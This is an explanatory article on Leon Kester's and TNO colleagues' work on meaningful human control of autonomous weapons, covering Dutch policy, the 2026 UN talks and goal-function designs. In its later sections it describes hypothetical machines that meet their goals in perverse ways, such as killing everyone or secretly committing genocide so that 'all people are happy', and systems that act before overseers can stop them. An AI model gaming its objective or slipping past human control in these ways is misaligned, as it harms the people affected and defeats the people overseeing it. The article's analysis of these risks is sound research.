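# Leon Kester on meaningful human control of autonomous systems and weapons

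## What meaningful human control means and why it is disputed

Leon Kester is a researcher at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, who studies how people can stay in control of machines that act on their own, nearly always with co-authors. In 2019 Kester and several TNO colleagues proposed that people should control a military system before its mission starts, by giving it an explicit goal function that contains ethical and legal values. Weapons are the hardest case for this proposal, because a commander who gives a weapon its goal function and then sends it off may no longer control what it attacks. That depends on what "meaningful human control" requires, and governments have argued over the phrase for more than ten years without agreeing on what it means.

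### Weapons, loops and responsibility

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Only autonomy in those two functions counts, so refuelling itself in mid-air does not make an aircraft an autonomous weapon. Even an old torpedo can have some of the relevant autonomy. In the Second World War, Germany used a model that ran for 400 metres, then switched on its microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The example comes from *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), a joint report by two councils that advise the Dutch government, the AIV on international affairs and the CAVV on public international law. Kester was one of four experts the councils consulted for it.

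Writers usually classify weapons by the human's role in the "loop", the process of choosing a target and engaging it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, as with the Tomahawk cruise missile, which flies to a target that a person has picked. With a human on the loop, the weapon picks and attacks targets by itself while a person supervises and can step in. Navies use the Goalkeeper, a close-in defence system on frigates, in this way. With a human out of the loop, nobody can halt the attack after activation. The Israeli Harpy, an unmanned aircraft, searches a set area and attacks enemy radar installations that match its programmed criteria. Its operators know the type of target, the area and the duration, but not which radar it will hit.

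A person "on the loop" may have the authority to stop an attack but not enough time to do so, which makes the last two arrangements less distinct than their labels suggest. AIV/CAVV conceded that a defensive engagement can be so short that the supervisor has no time to prevent a wrong one and can only shut the system down afterwards.

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, not machines, remain in control of decisions such as the use of force and answerable for them. Requiring people to be answerable is a response to what philosophers call the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. For example, a weapon might misread a sensor signal and destroy a bus. The commander could not have foreseen the error, the programmer did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would make no sense.

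The two Dutch councils did not think such a gap was inevitable. In 2015 they described a shift in accountability instead. Their later report, AIV/CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), named developers, commanders and operators among the individuals who can be held responsible under international criminal law for the unlawful use of a weapon. It also raised the possibility of strict state responsibility, particularly for technical failures, which would make a state responsible for the damage even if it took all due care. This would ensure that someone is held responsible without showing that any individual was at fault, so it leaves the philosophers' version of the worry largely unresolved.

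### How the phrase spread

The phrase entered the debate through Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. From 2013 the group pressed governments to require meaningful human control over individual attacks. That year, several non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on weapons that select and engage their own targets, arguing that they violate human dignity.

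The discussion soon moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Experts who met under the treaty in May 2014 and April 2015 could not agree even on what an autonomous weapon is. The campaigners' phrase had spread well beyond them by July 2015, when more than a thousand scientists and entrepreneurs signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

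States also took up the phrase quickly. Dutch ministers reported in May 2016 that nearly all states thought it very important that autonomous weapons remain under meaningful human control, though some used other words for it. Their written answers to the lower house of parliament, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016), also described a widely shared conviction that humans must ultimately decide on life and death. There was no agreement on the concept of meaningful human control itself.

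People who disagree about autonomous weapons can all endorse "meaningful human control" because the phrase specifies who should be in control but leaves open when, over what, and how closely. A state that owns missile defences can take it to mean that a person decides whether to switch the system on, while a campaigner can take it to mean that a person judges each target. Neither has to give anything up until someone tries to turn the phrase into a rule.

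Members of the Dutch Labour Party captured the difficulty in the same exchange when they asked whether "autonomous" simply means "without meaningful human control", and whether the debate should be about what is being controlled. The ministers replied that they had deliberately backed a working definition of autonomous weapons that covers some existing ones, because studying how people control today's systems helps to show what future systems will need. That is a sensible research programme, but it does not define meaningful human control.

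Five years later, in July 2021, the Dutch cabinet said it was disappointed that states had still not reached consensus on the term, in a reply to a parliamentary initiative note published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publication service. By 2022, rival terms included "sufficient human control", "appropriate human control", "human judgement" and "responsible governance".

### Dutch policy from 2015 to 2022

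The main contribution of the 2015 AIV/CAVV report was to distinguish the narrow loop, in which the weapon itself selects and engages a target, from a wider loop that includes it. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, in which people formulate objectives, select targets, choose a weapon, plan its use and consider the consequences for civilians. A human who is out of the narrow loop can still be in the wider one. AIV/CAVV even wrote that "the weapon does not make any decisions", because it only acts on rules that humans have defined and on signals from its sensors.

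On this view, a human still decides to use force when a weapon is autonomous, but does so earlier, when a commander chooses to deploy and activate it. The commander must then know how likely the system is to misinterpret its sensor data, and whether its programmed criteria leave room for attacks on false targets. The argument assumes, as the councils acknowledged, that people can foresee the weapon's behaviour well enough. This assumption is fairly easy to accept for a Harpy hunting radar installations, but much harder for a weapon that changes its own rules by learning.

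The government adopted this reasoning and explained how it would work in its answers in the 2016 Tweede Kamer exchange. It distinguished autonomous weapons, which stay under meaningful human control if people use them responsibly, from fully autonomous weapons, which are under no human control. The cabinet rejected the development and use of fully autonomous weapons in advance, although it considered a moratorium unfeasible then. For weapons that stay under meaningful human control, it relied on NATO's six-phase targeting process. In the earlier phases, people settle the mandate and the rules of engagement (orders on when and how a force may be used), choose the target and the weapon, and plan the attack, including an estimate of collateral damage and the precautions to take. They deploy the weapon at the end of phase five and assess what it did in phase six. The ministers concluded that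 a weapon may in principle select and attack targets autonomously if there is sufficient human control before and afterwards.

Several parties objected that this was too loose. The Green party, GroenLinks, wanted control "on the loop" as a minimum and favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Members of the Socialist Party asked whether human control was crucial at the moment of selection and attack, as many scientists and campaigners held. The ministers answered that it was not. They said that weapons that select and attack by themselves already exist, and that what matters is careful human deliberation beforehand and a commander who can account for the attack afterwards.

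The Dutch peace organisation PAX objected on more practical grounds that war changes fast, so criteria programmed in advance can soon be out of date, and civilians may be harmed as a result. When members of the liberal party D66 put this to the cabinet, the ministers replied that before deployment a commander must consider whether the safeguards for civilians would hold in rapidly changing circumstances, and should not use the weapon if it does not suit the situation. They added that very few scenarios would be suitable with the technology of the time.

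The answer is coherent, but it depends entirely on the commander predicting the battlefield at the moment of launch and how it may change while the weapon is out of reach. The Socialist members had asked where control ends for a weapon that stays in the air for a long time. The ministers said they could not give an exact boundary because every situation differs.

The councils' second report, from 2021 (English text dated 11 April 2022), was much stricter. AIV/CAVV now urged the government to pursue an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, preferably in a new protocol to the CCW. They did not regard this as new law, because international humanitarian law already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and to take precautions, and in their view a fully autonomous weapon cannot apply those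 rules by itself. They also recommended investing in what they now called semi-autonomous weapons, partly because no human reacts fast enough to stop an incoming hypersonic missile.

The report also described control in more detail than its predecessor had. The councils held that the people who decide whether to use a weapon need sufficient and effective control over it, which includes at least a basic understanding of the information involved and the context of deployment. They wanted control at every stage from design and procurement to use, and listed "machine ethics" among the ideas that developers should consider.

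The old ambiguity remained in the new vocabulary, however. The councils defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage specific targets "without human involvement". The Harpy is banned if this means involvement in the attack itself, but not if it means involvement anywhere in the targeting process. The second reading also exempts nearly everything else that a commander deliberately launches. Elsewhere in their summary, the councils described the banned weapons as ones that learn their own rules, which would exempt the Harpy for a different reason.

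The government replied on 17 June 2022, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022). The ministers fully accepted the advice to seek a ban. This was a change of position, since by their own account the Netherlands had long been among the states that wanted existing law clarified and were not ready to support a ban. They set the conditions that the definition must not be so broad that it could cover the Goalkeeper and the Patriot air-defence missile, nor so narrow that the ban has little effect, and that the states developing such weapons need to join.

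In the same letter, the ministers were more guarded about meaningful human control. They agreed with the councils that the term is really about human judgement in the use of a weapon, and they tied this to the law, which places its duties on the person who plans, decides on or carries out an attack. But they declined to adopt a specific definition, arguing that the necessary degree of control varies with the situation. Defending a ship against a missile on the open sea, for example, calls for different limits from a chaotic fight in a densely populated area. They also wrote that people can build control into different phases of a weapon's life, with companies and research institutes taking part during development. This last point could support a proposal like that of Kester and colleagues, though critics can point out that the legal duties fall on particular people making particular attacks.

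Questions in parliament continued after the advice was accepted. In February 2023 the D66 member Hammelburg asked the ministers what they had since done to bring about a ban (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg*, 2023).

### The UN talks in late 2026

The Netherlands chaired the CCW's group of governmental experts from 2024 to 2026, aiming for consensus on elements of future agreements, according to the government in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Jagtenberg en El Boujdaini* (2026). The Dutch chair drafted a "rolling text" of these elements and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states took the same view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

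In early September 2026 the group reached consensus on a non-binding document. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported that the Netherlands welcomed it as a significant breakthrough. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, called it heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

The treaty's review conference followed in Geneva in November. In its 18 November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross still urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Nieuws.nl's *Landen gaan werken aan regels voor autonome wapens* (2026). In 2016 the Dutch ministers had counted only twelve states that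 favoured additional restrictions. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

The week began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and early on Saturday 21 November the delegates replaced it with "elaborate" and dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. They agreed to elaborate "an instrument" by consensus and left its legal status open. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

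Løvold concluded that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. The Dutch government had considered that route in its 2022 letter to the Tweede Kamer but preferred to stay within the convention, because it includes all the relevant military powers and a treaty without them might have little effect.

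## Control through goal functions set before a mission

Before TNO had published a full proposal for how people could control autonomous weapons, Kester argued in public that such control was possible. Kester spoke at a meeting on these weapons in The Hague on 30 November 2017, together with Frans Osinga, an air commodore and professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy, and Miriam Struyk of PAX. The subtitle of *Autonome wapens* (2017), an account of the meeting in the Dutch military journal Militaire Spectator, is an unattributed quotation saying that even artificial intelligence that is more intelligent than humans can be controlled. The quotation shortens Kester's closing remark, which added the condition that systems may never pursue goals of their own.

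If a machine out-thinks people, they cannot control it by checking each of its steps, because they may not understand them. They might still control it if they set its goal and it cannot change that goal. At the meeting this was a statement of principle, and Kester admitted that a model of meaningful control can be hard to design. Systems would have to understand what they are doing and be able to work with people, and AI researchers knew little about either. Kester was still confident that "we" would not lose moral control. Struyk answered that faith in technical means has not always turned out well, and that people must always be able to recall a system.

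In slides for a 2018 talk, *Deep Dive AI*, Kester explained why a machine would need to understand itself. As the environment becomes more complex, the number of possible situations and actions grows so quickly that neither can designers specify all of a system's behaviour beforehand nor can the system learn it all. Kester proposed a system that monitors its own sensors, computing power and chances of reaching its goals, and adapts when something fails. Kester called this self-awareness, in a purely functional sense. On the last slide before the questions, Kester asked how people would keep control.

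*Telling autonomous systems what to do* (Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx, September 2018) proposes that if people can no longer prescribe procedures, their new role is to supply goal functions. These contain rules, norms, constraints and moral values, and they give every possible outcome of the machine's actions a utility, a number for how desirable it is. No one has to list the outcomes, because a goal function computes the utility from features such as how many people are hurt or how long a task takes. It can therefore also score a situation its writers did not foresee, provided they included the features that matter.

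TNO took the idea to the Dutch parliament in January 2019, for a round table on drones and killer robots. Its position paper, *Handhaving van de regels en fysieke verdediging* (2019), which lists Pieter Elands and Rogier van Keulen as contacts, already set out the main division of labour between legislature, commander, manufacturer and judge. The paper called the framework unfinished and the remaining technical challenges large, but maintained that these did not affect the principle.

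### The argument against the loop

Elands, Albert Huizing, Kester, Serena Oggero and Marieke Peeters, all at TNO, published the full proposal, *Governing Ethical and Effective Behaviour of Intelligent Systems*, in *Militaire Spectator* in June 2019. They wrote that a system must take the decisions that qualified people would take in the same situation if they had enough time and the relevant information. Commanders in combat often have neither, so meeting this standard would take more than copying what soldiers do now. Qualified people with plenty of time still disagree about how much risk to civilians is acceptable, so someone must also decide whose answer the system receives.

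The authors thought the vocabulary of loops added to the confusion in the debate. "In the loop" and "out of the loop" suggest that exactly one human is or is not part of a single unspecified control loop. In practice, they argued, people in various roles can control a system in different ways, and meaningful human control is a combination of measures. They also preferred "intelligent" to "autonomous", because "autonomous" suggests a machine that sets its own ethical goals.

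They next argued that present operations are a poor benchmark. Rules of engagement come from the political level, but people lower down often have to interpret them under time pressure. Commanders rarely quantify how their actions serve a mission's goals, and may instead count effort, such as sorties flown or munitions dropped. Control is also spread over many people and some software. For instance, militaries have already automated part of collateral damage estimation, and the designers of those algorithms decided what information counts and how to treat uncertainty. No single person can then follow who contributed what to the result, which is known as the problem of many hands.

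This is a fair criticism of anyone who compares autonomous weapons with an ideal human decision, but it does not show that goal functions would do better. The proposal also divides the work among many parties, including a legislature, a government, a commander, a manufacturer and a court. Elands and colleagues can claim that each has a separate, documented task, so an investigator would have records to examine.

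The most obvious way to build ethics into a machine is to give it rules, for example by programming the rules of engagement directly. Elands and colleagues granted that people can read rules and that it is generally clear when a machine has broken one. But nobody can write a rule for every situation, and rules can conflict. A rule to bring wounded people to safety quickly may favour one road and a rule not to endanger bystanders another, and neither rule determines which road to take. Elands and colleagues concluded that only a trade-off between the utilities of the actions can settle such a conflict. Lawyers often settle conflicts between rules by ranking them or adding exceptions, but that takes judgement at the moment of conflict, which a machine with a fixed list of rules lacks.

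### From the legislature to the court

A goal function combines several goals and gives each a weight. The article's example is a self-driving car that takes travel time, passenger comfort, environmental impact and road safety into account when it chooses a route. Elands and colleagues did not commit themselves to a formula, but the simplest function of this kind is a weighted sum:

U = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

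Each g measures how well a result meets one goal, each w is that goal's weight, and U is the total score.

In the military version, the legislature first writes the ethical goal function, which contains society's ethical and legal values, including the laws of war, and should preferably apply to any type of operation. The authors wanted it to be public, so that courts, allies and non-governmental organisations could inspect it, and wanted people to keep revising it as society and technology change, through what they called a socio-technological feedback loop. Once a mission has political approval, the government and the military authorities set its strategic goals and its constraints, the rules of engagement.

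The commander then uses these to write the mission goal function, which must comply with the ethical goals, the law and the rules of engagement. The function gives a value to every possible transition, meaning the change an action brings about, whereas a conventional order names an end state to reach. This idea comes from Aliman and Kester (2019), *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*. A system with such a function can still choose between partial successes when it cannot achieve the ideal result.

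As an exception, if a mission arises before an ethical goal function is available, the commander may fill in the ethical and legal part alone under time pressure, and the legislature can evaluate those choices. This is a large concession, because the design of ethical goal functions was still on the authors' research agenda in 2019. Any early user of the framework would have had to rely on this exception, leaving the moral choices with the officer whom the framework was meant to relieve of them.

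Once it has its function, the system estimates the current state of the world and predicts how each possible course of action would change it. Each course has several possible results, since a shot may miss or a road may be blocked, so the system has to combine their scores into one figure before it can compare courses. Elands and colleagues mentioned two ways to do this, either averaging the scores weighted by probability (the expected utility) or using only the score of the worst possible result. The system then selects the course with the best figure. The commander can question the system about hypothetical scenarios beforehand to find out what the function would lead it to do.

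The system explains its chosen course of action before carrying it out, and the commander can approve or veto it. During execution the system reports how well it is meeting the mission's goals, and the commander or an operator can abort if it performs far below expectations or departs from its function, for example because a component has failed. Leijser reported in *Killer robots* that Elands also spoke in favour of a "big red" kill switch at a symposium in Twente. However, a course of action is a sequence of actions, so a commander who approves one approves the overall plan without approving each attack individually.

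Anyone who uses these powers to intervene against a plan that the system derived from its goal function will have to answer for disregarding the limits set by the legislature or the military authorities, possibly before a court. The reasoning is consistent, because an officer who could override the function freely could also override the law it contains. A commander who approves a plan can still be liable for an illegal use of force, but the special duty to justify the decision falls on the person who rejects one. That gives an officer who doubts a plan a reason to let the machine proceed, which weakens the veto as a safeguard against a badly written function.

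Courts act last, judging who is accountable if something unlawful has happened. They use evidence and explanations from the commander, the manufacturer and the system. The manufacturer has to test the system before deployment against the ethical goal function and a range of mission goal functions and scenarios. In principle, a court could therefore distinguish a bad weight in a goal function from a bad order or a faulty product, and a different party would be accountable for each.

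### Separating goals from problem-solving

This division of responsibility only works if the goals are separate from the software that pursues them. In older systems, programmers often wrote the objectives into the problem-solving code, which makes them difficult to change after deployment. Elands and colleagues wanted people to specify the "what" in a goal function and leave the "how" to the system. An army could then give the same machine a new mission, or a legislature could revise the values in its goal function, without anyone rebuilding the software.

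Aliman, Kester and colleagues developed the theory behind this in *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems* (2019). They treated a system's problem-solving ability and its ethical ability, which is based on human values in numerical form, as perpendicular axes. The two axes also divide the responsibilities of the people involved. The term "orthogonality" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. His thesis is usually read as a warning, because it implies that a very capable machine need not have decent goals. Aliman and colleagues used it as a design principle. If intelligence does not determine goals, people can set the goals and let engineers improve the intelligence. However, the thesis is only that the two can vary independently, which does not establish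 whether engineers can keep them separate inside a real system.

TNO soon applied the same division outside the military. *Nederland en de ontwikkeling, toepassing en impact van AI-technologie in Europees perspectief*, Werkhoven's 2019 position paper for parliament, to which Kester contributed, made the government responsible for the ethical and legal parts of the goal function, the user or owner for the parts specific to a task, and the manufacturer for making the system follow both.

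In their 2019 article, Elands and colleagues restated Kester's 2017 condition as a prohibition, writing that the system must never be allowed to change its goal function. They suggested that secure-communication techniques such as blockchain might stop malicious people from interfering with the function. That would protect it from outsiders, but would not by itself ensure that a capable machine acts on it as the people who wrote it intended. On that problem, engineers have a requirement to meet but no method for meeting it.

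Society can change the goal function, but the machine cannot. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) later insisted that any such framework must be designed so that people can update it, because they could always be wrong about morality. The machine may still learn about the world. According to Werkhoven, a system whose model of its surroundings is too inaccurate would correct it with data collected on the spot, and there was as yet no adequate way to test and certify such systems. This gap also matters ethically, because a vehicle that does not recognise someone as a bystander will count no harm in hitting that person, however heavily the legislature weighted that harm.

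Elands and colleagues allowed for a compromise in which programmers could hard-code some rules, such as the rules of engagement, as red lines that no score can outweigh. They expected this to exclude some solutions with higher utility, but also to make the system easier to understand and trust.

### An invented example: two routes for the wounded

This example uses made-up numbers to illustrate each part of the mechanism. An unmanned vehicle must evacuate wounded people by one of two routes. Route A is fast, with a 90% chance of a good result, worth +100 on the goal function, and a 10% chance of harming bystanders, worth −200. Route B is slower but is certain to score +50.

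The expected utility of route A is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−200) = 90 − 20 = 70. This is higher than route B's 50, so a system that maximises expected utility takes route A. A system with the same goal function and the same facts takes route B if it chooses by worst case, because 50 is higher than −200.

Now suppose the legislature penalizes harm to bystanders more heavily. If h is the score for that harm, the expected utility of route A is 90 + 0.1h, which falls below 50 once h is below −400.

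| Score for harming bystanders | Expected utility of A | Score of B | Expected utility picks | Worst-case rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | 70 | 50 | A | B |
| −400 | 50 | 50 | either | B |
| −500 | 40 | 50 | B | B |

Whether the harm should count for −200 or −500 is a moral question, and the framework leaves it to the legislature. Whether to judge an action by its average or its worst-case outcome is also a moral question. Under expected utility, a likely benefit to the wounded can make up for a small risk to people who have no part in the mission. Under the worst-case rule it cannot, even if the risk is one in a million, and few people would want that rule for an ambulance. Yet Elands and colleagues introduced these rules as "aggregation algorithms", part of the way the system computes its answer, and did not assign the choice between them to anyone. If the choice counts as part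 of the "how", it falls to the manufacturer. That would bring back the problem Elands and colleagues had found in current software for estimating collateral damage, where designers decide how to treat uncertainty and commanders inherit the result. In principle, the legislature could prevent this by prescribing the aggregation rule along with the weights.

The commander's part of the goal function can also cancel the effect of the legislature's part. With harm valued at −500, the system chooses route B. If the commander then puts more value on speed and raises the value of the good result on route A from 100 to 120, the expected utility of A becomes 108 − 50 = 58, and the vehicle takes the risky road again, even though the ethical weight has not changed. The requirement that the mission goal function comply with the ethical one must therefore limit how large the military values may be relative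 to the ethical ones, but the article does not explain how anyone would check this.

Programmers could rule out route A, whatever the scores, with a red line that forbids any route with more than a 5% chance of harming bystanders. But if route B were blocked and every other road carried a 6% risk, the vehicle would stay where it was while the wounded waited. The 10% risk on route A is also only the system's estimate. With the original scores, route A loses its lead once the chance of harm exceeds one in six, so a modest error in perception can change the decision, just as a change in values can.

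Elands and colleagues wrote that the framework's claimed advantages still had to be validated through research. They announced "choice model experiments" for the coming year, in which researchers infer from people's choices how much weight they give to different things.

Kester and Elands also co-wrote a later TNO paper that gives the goal function a smaller role. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd et al., 2024) lists the ethical goal function as one method among many, alongside restrictions on where a system may be used, the selection of training data and the training of soldiers. According to the paper, no method can guarantee responsible behaviour in every situation, and the final control mechanism lies in the operation phase, which includes reviews before and after use as well as direct intervention.

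## Whether human values can be written into a goal function

A goal function gives people control of a machine only if they would accept the actions that score highest. The main technical objection to the proposal by Kester and colleagues is that a capable machine may meet a goal as written in a way that the people who wrote it would reject, which researchers call perverse instantiation. Forbidding the machine to change its goal function, as Elands and colleagues did, does not prevent this, because the machine is already following that function as written.

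### The goal of making everyone happy

Aliman and Kester collected several examples when they introduced augmented utilitarianism in 2019. In two of them, taken from Bostrom, a machine that must make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent smiles, and one that must make people happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The hardest case is from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose machine must make all people happy and does so by killing everyone. Nobody is then unhappy, so "all people are happy" is true in the strict logical sense.

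Aliman and Kester found two faults in such cases. One is a badly chosen goal. Happiness is ambiguous, and psychologists usually treat it as only part of well-being. PERMA, a common measure of well-being, has five elements: positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Someone with electrodes in the brain may have positive emotions but is unlikely to have the rest, so a goal of high well-being would rule the electrodes out.

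The goal "all people flourish" would not rule out killing everyone, because if nobody exists it is as true as "all people are happy". Aliman and Kester added their own case, in which a machine secretly commits genocide until only a few uninformed people remain, all of whom flourish and would do well on any psychological test.

They called the other fault the perspectival fallacy of utility assignment. The people who write the function score future states as if they were remote observers, and leave out their own judgement of the path to those states. Yet they rely on that judgement when they call the result perverse.

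A simpler repair would be to maximise total well-being, because an empty world then scores zero. But this would rank a huge population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one that is much better off, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 1,000 billion, while 10,000 billion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total ten times as high. Most people would still prefer the first population. Gustaf Arrhenius later proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of a certain set of ethical conditions.

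Aliman and Kester argued that this theorem does not apply to rankings that take into account the mental states of the people doing the ranking. They pointed out that people who already lived in the huge population might find it repugnant to move to the small, happy one, since most of them would have to die out or be killed. Which population is better then depends on which one people already live in. This approach avoids the theorem by ranking something other than populations, but the people doing the ranking may still have conflicting intuitions.

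### Scoring the transition and the judge's perspective

Their remedy is augmented utilitarianism, a framework for working out what a society wants its machines to do. Despite its name, it is not a theory of what people ought to do. It considers the outcome of an action (the focus of classical utilitarianism), the action itself (deontology), the agent (virtue ethics) and the perspective of the person judging.

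Aliman and Kester (2019) give the formal version in a companion paper, *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*. The title refers to a law of cybernetics which states that a system's responses must be at least as varied as the problems it faces. They imagined an attacker who looks for cases that a goal function scores differently from how most people would. Such cases are easy to find if the function omits something that affects moral judgement, such as emotion or culture. A machine that searches for the highest score tests the function in much the same way, without any malice.

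They wrote the classical function as U(s′), where s′ is the state of the world after the action. Their replacement is:

Uₓ(s, a, s′) = vₓ(mₓ((s, a, s′), Bₓ, Pₓ, Eₓ))

Here s is the starting state, a is the action and x is the person judging. The term mₓ is the mental state that the whole transition produces in that person, given their bodily sensations (B), past experience (P) and surroundings (E). The function vₓ turns this mental state into a number. Aliman and Kester called the formula naive and simplified, and did not specify vₓ.

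The starting state matters because a weapon could kill a soldier who is firing at it or one who has surrendered. If s′ records only that an enemy soldier is dead, U(s′) is the same in both cases, although the second killing is a war crime. Uₓ(s, a, s′) can score them very differently. A designer could get the same effect by including the history in s′ ("a soldier who had surrendered is dead"), so the formal difference between the two functions is smaller than it looks. In practice, the new notation has the advantage of making the history harder to forget.

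The new function also gives the right answer for Yampolskiy's machine, as long as living people consider the killing and score it very low. But the danger of perverse instantiation lies in actions that nobody has considered. A formula has to score those actions by extrapolating from the cases people did judge, and the machine can exploit errors in that formula just as it could exploit the original goal.

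### From one person's judgement to a society's

Aliman and Kester conceded that ethical goal functions can only be approximate, because people cannot score every possible future scenario. Their approximation for a whole society is:

U_Total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Each C is a group of related, measurable parameters. Each person n chooses a function f, which determines, for example, whether additional harm counts more or less as harm increases. Each person also divides a total weight of 1 among the groups, so the result is a kind of vote. People have to agree on the list of parameters, the method of adding up and a way to check the result, but not on the weights. A panel of experts, for example from the legislature, could stand in for the population.

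Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people vote on how much avoiding harm and speed should count. The first gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.4 and 0.6. A careful action scores 1 for avoiding harm and 0.2 for speed, while a fast one scores 0.5 and 1. The first person's totals are 0.92 for the careful action and 0.55 for the fast one, and the second person's are 0.52 and 0.80. The careful action has the higher combined total, 1.44 to 1.35, although the second person clearly prefers the fast one.

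This is ordinary majority politics, but with a weapon it is unclear who should get a vote, because the formula counts the members of the society that writes the function, while the people most at risk usually live elsewhere. Heijnen and colleagues mentioned citizens in a mission area as one of the "unaccustomed" groups that designers might involve, but had not yet worked out how to involve them.

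The approximation also loses much of the full formula's advantage. A person's reaction to a transition enters only through the weights and any emotional parameters on the list. If nothing on the list falls sharply when people die, killing everyone could score well again. Aliman and Kester allowed legal rules as constraints on the function, and these look like a more dependable safeguard than the weights for extreme cases.

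They suggested using simulations to find the weights, because people are poor at predicting how they will feel about future events. Participants would experience a possible event through a film, an audio story or, eventually, virtual reality, while researchers measured how pleasant or unpleasant the participants found it from moment to moment. Adding up these measurements over time and across participants would give a score for the event.

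The length of the simulation then affects the score. A ten-minute film with nine pleasant minutes at +1 and one minute of massacre at −5 scores +4, while three uneventful minutes at +1 score only +3. Researchers could correct for length, but they would still have to decide how much a minute of horror counts against a minute of pleasure, which is the kind of moral weight they were supposed to learn from the simulation.

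As the last part of the remedy, society would revise the goal function at regular intervals, much as it holds elections, and check it against something like public satisfaction with the machines. This is a sensible way to handle changing values and mistakes that people notice. It helps less with the secret genocide, which nobody notices, or with a weapon whose first mistake kills someone.

### What the 2022 chapter claims

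In their 2022 chapter on moral programming, Aliman and Kester claimed less for moral models than before, describing them as heuristics that provisionally approximate a changing morality. They wrote that such a model generally assumes people know all the relevant options or outcomes before deployment. But human moral decisions often involve inventing a new option or discarding an old value, which Aliman and Kester thought the AI of the time could not do.

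They went further and argued that nobody can both control an entity and truly align it with human values, because true alignment, in their sense, requires the entity to understand moral explanations. People can try to control a machine that lacks this understanding, but they cannot truly align it. A machine that had it might come to share human values, but in the long run people could no more control it than they can control each other. The argument depends on a strict definition of understanding, and its premise about what AI cannot do is more open to dispute for the far more capable systems of 2026.

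People may also act too late to control a system. Aliman and Kester took an example from Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who in 1960 imagined an automatic bottle factory set to maximise production. Its owner goes bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Similarly, a system may explain its plans correctly, but people may take too long to understand the explanation and stop it.

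This weakens the standard that Elands and colleagues set in 2019, that a system must decide as qualified people would if they had enough time and information. The standard concerns behaviour, so a machine could in principle meet it without understanding morality, as a calculator gets sums right without understanding arithmetic. But qualified people can also notice that all the available options are bad and think of another, and there is no reason to expect this of a machine with a fixed model. The commander's power to veto or abort was the protection against such failures, but it does little if the commander understands the problem too late. The standard is still reasonable to test systems against, but a goal function cannot guarantee that a system will meet it in untested situations.

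Aliman and Kester suggested connecting people and machines more closely, for instance by giving the system live information about a person's bodily state. They acknowledged the cost and the risks to privacy and security. They also recommended that the system ask a person, rather than decide by probability, when the stakes are high and the moral model is uncertain. Both ideas require human input while the system is running, which fits poorly with a weapon that receives its values beforehand and then acts alone.

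### The choice experiments

In 2025, Kester co-published choice experiments of the kind that Elands and colleagues had announced, but they concern automated cars, not weapons.

In the first of the two, *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) tried to establish which features belong in a car's ethical goal function. They asked 100 people, mostly students, to rate the relevance of each feature from 1 to 5 in a set of traffic scenarios. The scores for four features differed significantly between life-or-death situations and ordinary driving.

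| Feature | Life-or-death situations | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |

A single set of weights would therefore misrepresent these participants. They understandably cared less about traffic law when someone might die, but a military goal function could not give the laws of war less weight when lives are at risk, because those laws exist for such situations. The participants split almost evenly on whether the list of features was complete, and Gros and colleagues added environmental harm and energy efficiency based on their suggestions.

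The second experiment produced an actual function. For *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues recruited 89 people on a university campus, 78% of them students, and excluded two after attention checks. Each of the remaining 87 answered 24 questions, choosing between two actions by a car or rejecting both. The options differed in physical harm, psychological harm, environmental harm, the legality of the car's action, the victim's responsibility for the danger, and how much of their life the victim had already lived. The researchers then estimated the weight of each factor from these choices, using a standard statistical model in which an option becomes more likely to be chosen as its weighted score rises.

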